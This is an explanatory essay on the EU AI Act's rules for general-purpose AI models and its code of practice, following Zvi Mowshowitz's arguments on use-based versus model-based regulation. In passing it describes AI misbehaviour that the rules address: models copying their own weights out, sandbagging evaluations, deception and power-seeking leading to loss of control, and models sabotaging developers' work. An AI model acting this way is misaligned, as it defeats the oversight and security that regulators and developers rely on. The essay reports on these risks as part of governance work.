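# Zvi Mowshowitz on the EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI

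## The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and the code of practice

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who publishes long weekly posts on artificial intelligence. He worries most that people could lose control of advanced AI, and he judges laws mainly by whether they make that less likely. He opposes regulating AI only by how it is used, but he called the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI "surprisingly excellent".

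Those two opinions concern different parts of the same law. The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, has one set of rules for AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. Another set covers general-purpose AI models, the large language models and similar networks that developers build into many such products. Marcelin writes in the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) that the Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose and models according to their capabilities.

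The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021. Its proposal sorted AI into unacceptable, high and limited risk and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The Parliament and the Council of member states later added a chapter on them. Gasiola, in Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), attributes the change to the attention these models were getting during negotiations over the law.

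### Rules for uses

The top level of the Act's use-based layer consists of practices it bans outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine, among them social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth covers systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

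The tier below the bans covers "high-risk" uses, which stay legal but carry mandatory requirements. It includes software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, as well as safety components in transport networks and surgical robots. The underlying model's ability hardly matters here, so a small, old model that filters job applications is high-risk even though a far more capable one that writes poems is not.

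### Rules for models

Articles 51 to 55, by contrast, attach duties to the model itself, whatever anyone later does with it. The legal definition of a general-purpose model, which appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers any model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

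The definition leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. However, the European Commission also applies the rules to a model used internally if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the Union.

Four duties fall on every provider, the Act's word for a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider must:

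- keep technical documentation of the model, including how it was trained and tested, and hand it to the AI Office (the Commission body that supervises these models) on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rightsholders who have opted out of having their work mined
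- publish a summary of the content used for training

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties but still need a copyright policy and a public summary. The Commission interprets "open-source" strictly, so a licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires separate permission above a certain number of monthly users. The exemption does not apply to models classified as having systemic risk.

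The heavier duties apply to providers whose models pose systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to "be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning through the products that other companies build on the model. The definition is very wide, but it does not mention loss of control, Mowshowitz's chief worry. The Commission's guidance explicitly includes risks from losing control over the model.

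A provider whose model carries systemic risk must notify the Commission, and Article 55 adds four more duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level, from development onwards. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders. The AI Office interprets "serious incident" to include the theft of a model's parameters and self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own parameters out of the developer's computers.

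### The compute threshold

A model has high-impact capabilities if it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. This is hard to measure in advance, so under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, a model is presumed to qualify if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it should not qualify.

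For a language model of the usual kind, a simple formula gives the training compute:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The 6 comes from the way training works. Running one token forward through the network costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about four more. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

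6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is 3.6 times the EU threshold, but a little over a third of the 10^26-operation threshold in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. The same model can therefore trigger the heavier duties in the EU without reaching the Californian threshold. The example is close to Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train.

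Companies can also calculate the number of operations from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Training the model in the example would take about 53 days on 16,000 chips that each peak at 989 trillion operations a second and run at half that speed.

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out which compute counts toward the total. Fine-tuning counts, and so does generating private synthetic data, including any that the developer discards, so a company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. Safety testing and failed experiments don't count. Neither does the compute used to train the parent model in distillation, where a developer trains a smaller model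 to imitate a larger one. A distilled model could therefore gain a good deal of ability from its parent and stay under the threshold, in which case only a decision by the Commission would subject it to the same rules as models above the threshold.

The opposite problem, too many models over the threshold, has had more attention. In mid-2025 Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25, with 22 more that it could not rule out. The count is rough because many developers publish too little to calculate from. For some models Epoch estimated compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The number has surely grown since then. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would pass the threshold in the coming months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103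 to 306 such models by the end of 2028.

The people who drafted the code expected its strictest part to cover 5 to 15 providers at a time. In mid-2025 that was still about right, since the 33 models on Epoch's list came from twelve developers, but it is less clear whether it will hold as more companies reach this scale. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, sees a discrepancy between the drafters' figure and Epoch's, but Epoch's figure counts models rather than providers.

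The more serious problem is that the legal test changes as the most advanced models improve, while the numerical threshold is fixed. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but there is no automatic formula for doing so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points this out and cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. Bertuzzi found that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of late July 2026.

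Raising the threshold to 10^26 would be only a temporary fix. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection that the largest training runs will grow 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold in about eighteen months. It also projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so California's threshold has a similar problem.

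### How the code came about

Articles 53 and 55 are broad on purpose, because a law that named particular tests would be out of date before it applied. But a company cannot tell from the phrase "state of the art" what will satisfy the regulator. European standards bodies normally supply the missing detail. Prović, who works at the AI Office, explains that this can take years, and the duties were due to start in August 2025, so the code is a stopgap until the standards exist.

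The drafting began in July 2024. The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead it, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with assessing systemic risk, reducing it by technical means, and governing it within companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures. By the European Commission's count, more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders and member states took part, and the experts reviewed over 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops.

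The experts published successive drafts and revised each one after comments. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which all thirteen signed, had two commitments for every provider and sixteen more for providers of models with systemic risk. The Act had called for a finished code by 2 May 2025. The experts missed that date, and the Commission published the final version on 10 July.

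The code of practice has three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting models. The copyright chapter sets rules for web crawling, such as respecting a site's machine-readable opt-out, and requires a contact point for complaints. Following this chapter does not protect a company from copyright suits. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and commits their providers to assess and reduce a set of dangers, including loss of control.

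### What a company gains by signing

Signing is voluntary, and the Commission maintains that the code adds no duties to those in the Act. Signatories get an easier way to show that they are obeying the law. For this to apply, the AI Office and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, had to find the code adequate, and they did so at the start of August 2025.

Following the code gives a company only limited legal protection. The code's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A formal European standard would give more protection, because a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply.

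The practical benefit of signing is larger. The European Commission will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code, and it may treat their commitments as a mitigating factor when setting fines. A company that doesn't sign has to prove compliance by other means, such as a gap analysis comparing its measures with the code's, and should expect more requests for information and for access to its models. A company may sign only some chapters, but it then loses the benefit for the rest. Any signatory can withdraw at any time.

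The code is voluntary, but providers that don't follow it have to do their own paperwork from scratch, under closer inspection. Prović is therefore probably right that most providers will find the code the practical route.

### The timetable

The two layers of the Act run on different clocks.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
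| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those providers |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

For the first year, providers of new models had legal duties that nobody could enforce. The AI Office promised that during that year it would treat signatories of the code as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

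The last two dates in the table are postponements. Under the original Act, all the rules would have applied by August 2027. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The lawmakers' stated reasons were that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, member states had been slow to set up their authorities, and compliance was proving a heavier burden than expected. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems. The EU did not delay the rules for general-purpose models, and their enforcement began on the day originally planned.

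## Does the Act target the right risks? His case against regulating AI by use

Mowshowitz made his fullest case against regulating AI by use while writing about California. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at the largest AI models. According to Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* (2024), the bill's main requirement was that a developer that spent $100 million on a model write, publish and follow a safety plan. Newsom objected that the bill did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Fortune (2024) reported that he wanted a future bill to cover only AI that operates in such settings and makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. That is close to the AI Act's high-risk tier, and Mowshowitz used the Act as his example of what regulating by use leads to.

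### The argument

Mowshowitz argues that because these models are general, people can quickly turn a sufficiently capable one to almost any function. A rule against one use therefore leaves the dangerous ability in place and relies on every user to obey. A company that runs the model on its own servers has a little control over what customers do with it, but if it publishes the weights (the model's trained parameters), it has none, and a list of forbidden uses won't deter a hostile state or a terrorist group.

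He also expects future models to be smarter than people and to act on their own, often because someone deliberately set them up that way. Rules for users do not bind such a system, and nobody can recall a model once copies are loose. He concludes that danger is a property of the model, and that only its developer could prevent a catastrophe "without massive intrusions into everything".

The opposing slogan, which Mowshowitz attributes to the journalist Timothy Lee, among others, is "safety is not a model property", meaning that harm depends on context. An email asking someone to open an attachment may be routine or fraudulent, and the model that drafts it often lacks the information to distinguish the two. This argument is good for fraud but weaker for instructions to make a pathogen, which are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, and it hardly applies to a system that pursues goals no user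 gave it. The disagreement is therefore largely about what AI will become. Mowshowitz partly concedes this in *AI #38*, a weekly post from November 2023. He writes that if someone convinced him that AI would remain just another important consumer product, he would find the case for releasing models openly reasonable, and only practical questions about misuse would remain.

Mowshowitz also objects to the cost of use-based rules, which fall on everyone who deploys AI. He predicts that deployers will have to ensure or prevent a growing list of things, and that many of these requirements will be vague, and absolute where SB 1047 asked only for "reasonable care". He expects small companies and academics, whom SB 1047 exempted, to suffer most. He wrote that such regulation "looks like the EU AI Act." Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, shared this worry and pointed to an existing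 California rule that makes would-be state contractors document all their uses of generative AI. Mowshowitz says he is willing to discuss accepting high economic costs for a large cut in existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of control, but he thinks use-based rules impose such costs with almost no safety benefit.

This overstates the Act's cost. According to CFG's *EU AI Act*, an explainer from a Brussels think tank, the law's requirements depend on each system's "intended purpose", roughly the use its developer had in mind. Most software falls outside the high-risk list, so few requirements apply to a chatbot that tracks parcels.

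He is right that the list concentrates on what he calls mundane harms, such as unfair hiring or lending. He thinks society can deal with those as they appear. Society may be able to, but neither that nor testing a frontier model for weapons knowledge helps someone whom a faulty program has just turned down for a job. His argument shows that use-based rules can't replace rules for models, but not that they are worthless for the problems they were written for.

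### Two cases

Suppose a small company sells a program that uses a modest language model to rank job applicants, and a leading lab trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and offers it as a general assistant. The lab's model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, but nobody markets it for that, or for hiring, credit or any other use on the high-risk list.

| Rules in the Act | CV-screening program | Frontier model |
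|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Do not apply | Do not apply |
| High-risk duties | Apply from December 2027 | Do not apply |
| Basic duties for general-purpose models | Apply only to the maker of the underlying model, if it is general-purpose | Apply |
| Systemic-risk duties | Do not apply | Apply |

The CV program will need safeguards such as risk management and human oversight, even though the worst it can do is treat applicants unfairly, which is a serious but limited harm. No use-based rule applies to the frontier model. If a customer built a weapon with its help, criminal law would apply to the customer, but only after the fact.

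Mowshowitz's criticism would be correct if the Act regulated AI only by use, because the law would then burden the hiring program and miss the model that could contribute to mass deaths. However, the frontier model is over the compute threshold, so its developer has all the systemic-risk duties. In December 2026, the lab already has enforceable obligations, while most of the CV company's do not yet apply because the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

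A third case is harder for model-level regulation, in which a developer uses far less training compute to produce a small model that can provide the same information about weapons. Newsom warned in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered. Mowshowitz didn't believe this was his real reason, because Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a broader bill. Mowshowitz is probably right about Newsom's motives, but the technical point doesn't depend on them. Ashwinee Panda, whom Mowshowitz quotes, also said that distillation would bring dangerous capabilities to small models.

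*The EU AI Act*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise describes the EU's compute threshold as somewhat arbitrary and an imperfect proxy for when a model starts to help with cyberattacks or terrorism. Such a threshold is best at catching a new ability when it first appears, usually in the largest models. It may miss later models that have the same ability but were trained with less compute.

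### The reader who objected

Near the end of *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz argues that if governments can regulate neither compute nor models, they are left with only "a choice between an EU-style regime and doing essentially nothing". One reader replied that this seemed to imply that the Act had no compute or model-level governance, "which seems false as far as I can tell". The reader quoted a summary of the systemic-risk duties and the 10^25 threshold, and wondered whether the disagreement was only semantic.

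The reader was right about the law. The Act had by then been in force for almost two months, and it included a chapter on general-purpose models. Because the EU had adopted model-level rules, "EU-style regime" was a poor name for what is left when a government rules them out. The phrase makes sense only if it refers to the use-based part of the Act.

California also avoided the two bad options Mowshowitz had described. In 2025 it adopted SB 53, a law aimed at frontier models. He had allowed for this, listing reasons why Newsom might change his mind.

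He returned to the subject in mid-2025 while discussing US policy. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had rejected a single AI law and wanted agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration to regulate AI within their own fields. Mowshowitz called this a regime based on use cases, which "when done on its own is the EU approach and doomed to failure".

The words "on its own" limit Mowshowitz's prediction of failure to a regime that has only use-based rules. As a criticism of the plan Kratsios described, that prediction follows from his argument. The comparison with Europe still fails, because the EU also regulates models. Mowshowitz clearly knew this, since in the same post he welcomed the labs' commitment to the safety chapter of the EU's code, so "the EU approach" looks like a loose label rather than a mistake about the law. Readers who know the Act only through that remark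 would still misunderstand it.

The label does fit two earlier versions of the Act: the Commission's original 2021 proposal and the version three large member states tried to get in November 2023.

### The fight over foundation models

"Foundation model" was the usual term in 2023 for what the Act now calls a general-purpose AI model. That October, negotiators settled on a tiered approach, with transparency duties for all foundation models and stricter rules for the most capable. In November, France, Germany and Italy turned against it. According to *AI Act at risk* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the three favoured self-regulation through a code of conduct, under pressure from AI companies at home. Meyer (2023) explains in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the law would then have covered the ChatGPT app, but not GPT-4, the model behind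 it.

Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, argued for regulating AI by use in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison posted on his blog. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," Mensch wrote. He pointed out that people can write malware in the programming language C, and that the law responds by banning malware and strengthening networks, not by regulating C. He considered language models a more abstract tool of the same kind and saw nothing in their behaviour that justified different treatment.

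François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, took a similar view in a passage that Willison (2023) also posted. He accepted that reckless deployment of some harmful applications and monopolistic behaviour by some language model providers might need regulation. But he thought limits on a model's size or compute made no more sense than limits on the size of a database, and would not "age well".

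One weakness in Mensch's analogy is that someone who wants to write malware in C has to know how, whereas a capable model can supply the knowledge and do much of the work. Models could do far less of this in 2023, so his claim about their behaviour was easier to defend then than now. Chollet was right that a fixed number becomes outdated, as the rapid growth in the number of models above 10^25 FLOP has shown. But the Act still lets a developer train as large a model as it likes, provided it meets the extra duties that apply above the threshold.

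The governments also called the tiers a "regulation in the regulation" and a danger to innovation and to the Act's risk-based approach, according to Euractiv reporting that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #38*. Meyer also points to national interests. The German government was championing Aleph Alpha, a local AI company, and Mistral's lobbying was led by Cédric O, a co-founder who had been Emmanuel Macron's digital minister until the year before. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, rejected the governments' proposal. He argued that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information, which was what the Parliament was already asking for.

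Mowshowitz sided with the Parliament, in harsher terms. In *AI #38* he wrote that putting the heaviest duties on the most capable models is "obviously what one should do", even for people who think models at GPT-4's level need little or no regulation. He searched Mistral's objections for a specific requirement that would cause trouble and found none. He asked how Mistral, with about 20 employees and what he considered a mediocre model, was going to train a model worth worrying about if it couldn't manage even light duties.

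Mowshowitz called it "madness" to regulate applications but not models, especially where developers could release models openly. He feared that if the Act dropped its rules for foundation models and kept the rest, Europeans would lose useful products while developers focused on the most dangerous kind of AI to escape regulation. He preferred no Act at all if that was the only version available.

On 8 December 2023 negotiators reached a deal that kept duties for general-purpose models. The Center for AI Safety reported in its *AISN #29* newsletter that the deal regulated high-risk uses such as hiring and credit pricing. Despite the lobbying, it also required risk assessment and mitigation for all general-purpose systems, according to the newsletter. The final law puts those duties only on models with systemic risk.

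Few of the people who had fought over the issue were satisfied. DataEthics' *How the EU Became World Champion in Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Macron, who had wanted voluntary rules for foundation models, was still worried about innovation three days after the deal. Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023) criticizes the Act from the other direction, for lacking mandatory basic safety standards. Its example is Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral released openly two days after the deal and which matched or beat the much larger GPT-3.5 on many tests.

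Mowshowitz put off his verdict on the Act. In *AI #42*, from December 2023, he says he deliberately left it out because press coverage had been "terrible at telling us what is in the bill". Earlier that month, in *AI #41*, he had called most European steps of a certain kind "obviously terrible", but he said this while discussing an American bill on AI companies' liability for what their models write.

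From 2023 to 2025, Mowshowitz consistently argued for regulating the most capable models and not relying on rules about uses, but he came to talk about the Act differently. In November 2023 he described its opponents as trying to kill "the part that might protect us". By the autumn of 2024 he was using the Act as shorthand for regulation without that part, even though the part had become law.

### The case for repeal

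Some critics want to repeal the whole Act. *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, published in Silicon Continent, a newsletter on the European economy, argues that Europe is falling behind and that the law will make this worse. It counts 40 large foundation models from US companies in a year, 15 from China and three from the EU. It also cites Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's principal drafter at the Commission, who partly blames bad timing. The Council was a week from finalising its position when ChatGPT appeared, and the sudden arrival of general-purpose AI brought "enormous time pressure" and encouraged "apocalyptic scenarios".

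The model counts show that Europe is behind, but they do little to explain why. They match the figures for 2024, and the Act's duties for model developers didn't begin until August 2025. Fear of the coming rules may have put off some investors, though Europe also has less capital for AI and fewer large technology companies. Mazzini's more specific complaint is that lawmakers added a major part of the law in a hurry, and I suspect many people in Brussels would agree.

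Mowshowitz agrees with much of the economic criticism. He thinks use-based rules are "no way to run a civilized economy", and that the EU runs its economy this way "across the board". In 2023 he took some comfort in this, because Europe had so many other barriers to building competitive AI that he had little fear of its companies pressuring the leading labs.

But he and the supporters of repeal object to different things. Mazzini counts the late response to general-purpose AI as part of what went wrong, while Mowshowitz sees the rules for those models as the main reason to have the Act. Full repeal would remove them along with the hiring and credit rules, which he would gladly drop. In 2023 he judged the Act by whether it covered foundation models, and the final law does.

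## His verdict on the code's safety chapter

The Act's duties for the most capable models are so general that what they require in practice depends largely on the code. In *AI #125*, his weekly post from mid-July 2025, Mowshowitz called the code "surprisingly excellent" and thought it "might have actually useful teeth". The Commission had published the final text about a week earlier.

Mowshowitz wrote only a few paragraphs about the code, mostly on its safety chapter. He found the chapter similar to what Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, Google and OpenAI were already doing. He thought it went further in some places, especially in formal procedures and the reports companies have to file.

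The labs already relied on voluntary safety policies. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts about advanced AI, recounts the history of these policies in *Only the US can make us ready for AGI* (2025). Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. It set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and committed Anthropic not to train or deploy a model beyond a threshold without the matching safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies over the following year. Nobody outside the companies could enforce these promises, and Anthropic had already retreated from one of its own.

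### The framework and the four risks

In the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) start from the same idea. Each signatory must write a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces systemic risk, what safeguards it would need at each level of danger, and when it expects to reach the next level. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

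Regulators have not had such forecasts before. AI Futures expects them to help officials a good deal, because hardly anyone is better placed to predict AI development than the experts inside these companies.

Next, the company must identify the risks its model poses. According to the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, every signatory has to consider four:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials much easier or more harmful.
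- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

In mid-2025, no lab's policy covered all four risks on the code's list. Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the code, points out in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that Anthropic's policy did not address manipulation and did not manage cyber risks comprehensively. Meta's left out loss of control. So the list went beyond even the policy of Anthropic, whose practice Mowshowitz thought was closest to the code.

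The list fits his view of what AI law should target. All four dangers come from what a model can do, whatever its developer markets it for. The list therefore covers a general assistant that could help build a weapon, a case the Act's use-based rules miss. Loss of control has its own entry, and the possible causes include deception, self-replication and power-seeking.

Rights groups disliked the same narrowing. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, explains that early drafts also listed infringements of fundamental rights, but the third draft moved these to a category that companies had to address only if they found such a risk. The drafters thought the businesses building products on a model were better placed to deal with these risks. CDT replied in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that existing EU law does not cover the rights risks that come from the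 models themselves. In the final text, companies must still consider non-discrimination, privacy and other rights when they look for further risks, but they decide whether any risk to these rights is systemic.

Mowshowitz also quotes David Manheim, who agreed that the Act and the code identify some of the critical risks of advanced AI but objected that these are "in no sense" systemic risks as the term is used elsewhere. In finance, for example, a systemic risk is the danger that one bank's failure will cause others to fail. A terrorist attack with an engineered virus could kill many people without any such chain of failures.

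Manheim is right about the word "systemic". An appendix to the chapter treats "compounding or cascading" effects as contributing to a systemic risk, but not as essential to one. However, the Act has its own legal definition of the term, so the odd name doesn't change what companies must do.

### Testing, and who does it

For each risk, a company must model how the harm could come about and estimate its probability and severity. Papadatos considers this a major advance, because labs had typically only compared test results with capability thresholds. But the estimate can be a label such as "moderate" rather than a number, so a careless company could satisfy the wording without learning much.

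The tests must be at least "state of the art" and include open-ended exploration. Testers must match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model. They must also guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

Mowshowitz paid most attention to testing by outsiders. He wrote that signing the code would require the top labs to give external researchers "jailbroken" versions of their models for independent evaluation of all systemic risks, and to guarantee qualified researchers access. He added that "it definitely could be done."

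His summary gets the main point right but merges two duties. Before release, qualified independent evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk. After release, the company must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. "Jailbroken" is a loose word for the version with the fewest safeguards, since jailbreaking means bypassing existing safeguards. The chapter's example is a "helpful-only" model, one not given the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and the company has to provide it only if it exists.

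Mowshowitz leaves out two exceptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. The reference model must have completed the code's full assessment or have been on the market before the code came out, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must not score materially higher on tests of general or dangerous abilities, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. The exception would suit a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, but a model with a real advance in dangerous capabilities should not qualify.

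The second exception applies only to testing before release. A company may go ahead without qualified evaluators if it searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint any. It must then account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the omission to the AI Office.

"Guaranteed access" is also too strong, because the company sets the selection criteria and chooses the evaluators. No individual researcher has a right to test a model. The chosen evaluators do get useful protection, because the company may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

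Markus Anderljung, one of the drafters, gave a more careful summary. Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* quotes him saying companies need external evaluators if a model might "pose greater risk than models already on the EU market".

### Deciding what is safe enough

For each of the four risks, a company must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail. If the risk is too high, the company cannot proceed until it has reduced the risk, and it may have to withdraw a model already on the market.

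The weakness is that the company itself decides how much risk is acceptable. According to Transformer, The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, complained that providers had obtained "unilateral discretion over the most fundamental aspects of risk management". Two companies with equally dangerous models could reach opposite decisions about release, and both could plausibly claim to have followed the code.

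Papadatos would also prefer that regulators set the limits. His example is aviation, where the US authority allows less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. But he admits that such limits are hard to define for every AI risk while the methods for managing those risks are immature.

Critics had complained about vagueness throughout the drafting. In Hyperdimensional's *On the EU AI Code of Practice*, Dean Ball and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote that the first draft covered the right questions but left many unanswered. Inference Magazine, like Mowshowitz, was pleasantly surprised, in its case by the third draft. But in *The uphill battle to "mitigate the risks"*, it counted 107 uses of "appropriate" in the safety section and wondered who would decide what that meant. The final text leaves this largely open, defining the word as "suitable and necessary"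 to achieve the purpose of assessing or reducing systemic risk.

Siméon Campos of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, defends the code's flexibility in the talk *The EU Code of Practice*. He argues that focusing on outcomes leaves companies room to find better methods.

AI Futures hopes that the phrase "state of the art" will make the rules stricter over time, because when one lab improves its safety practices, the EU could require the rest to catch up. The chapter's glossary supports this, since it defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice. But in a reply to a reader, AI Futures reported hearing that the AI Office would probably interpret the phrase as "really good by industry standards". Under that interpretation, a company could be some way behind the leader and still comply.

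### Safeguards, security and reports

The chapter lets companies choose their own safeguards. They can filter training data, monitor what users ask, train a model to refuse certain requests, or release it in stages, as long as the safeguards hold up well enough against people trying to break them.

The security rules are more specific. A company must protect its models from insiders and from outside groups other than states. The glossary describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million for the operation. It also includes AI models among the possible insiders, so companies must take steps to stop a model from copying itself to outside systems or sabotaging their work. The explicit minimum does not include defence against hostile states, although companies must consider "other expected threat actors". None of these duties apply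 to a model less capable than one anybody can already download.

Mowshowitz's remark about filing reports fits the chapter's reporting requirements well. For each model, the company sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions those reasons would no longer hold. The report includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report every six months.

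The report is due by the time the model goes on sale, but a company acting in good faith can send a shorter interim version then and the full one up to 15 business days later. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank, objected to reports arriving after release. AI Futures prefers the delay, because safety teams under pressure not to hold up a launch would write worse reports. Farrell's argument is stronger if the report is meant to stop a dangerous release. The company must finish its own assessment before release but does not need the AI Office's approval, so officials may not discover a bad assessment until the model is in use.

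The public sees much less. Papadatos writes that companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but the chapter requires this only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. AI Futures counts weak public transparency among the code's main shortcomings.

Companies must also report serious incidents, with a deadline that runs from when they learn that their model was involved:

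| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

AI Futures notes that without such a rule, the authorities might never hear that a model had escaped and was copying itself.

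### Would the teeth be useful?

Earlier international agreements on AI safety, such as the one companies signed in Seoul in 2024, were not backed by law. The European think tank interface (2025) argues that the code matters because it is tied to legislation that the EU can enforce. That is the best reason to think the code will be effective, but Papadatos doubts that the Act's fines will deter labs whose spending far exceeds their revenue.

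Mowshowitz passes on Yoshua Bengio's endorsement of the safety chapter, noting that Bengio is a co-author. Bengio and the other chairs called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world". They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that nobody there had the job of following frontier AI developments.

AI Futures offers a more useful assessment because it did not help lead the drafting and shares Mowshowitz's fear of losing control of AI. It calls the code "a win for humanity" but expects the code's influence to fade when it matters most. As labs approach AI that can do their research for them, they may keep their best models for internal use. They would then send fewer reports to Brussels and care less about the European market. AI Futures thinks the threat models, security measures and relationships with outside evaluators could outlast the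 EU's leverage, since the companies would still have their own reasons to keep them.

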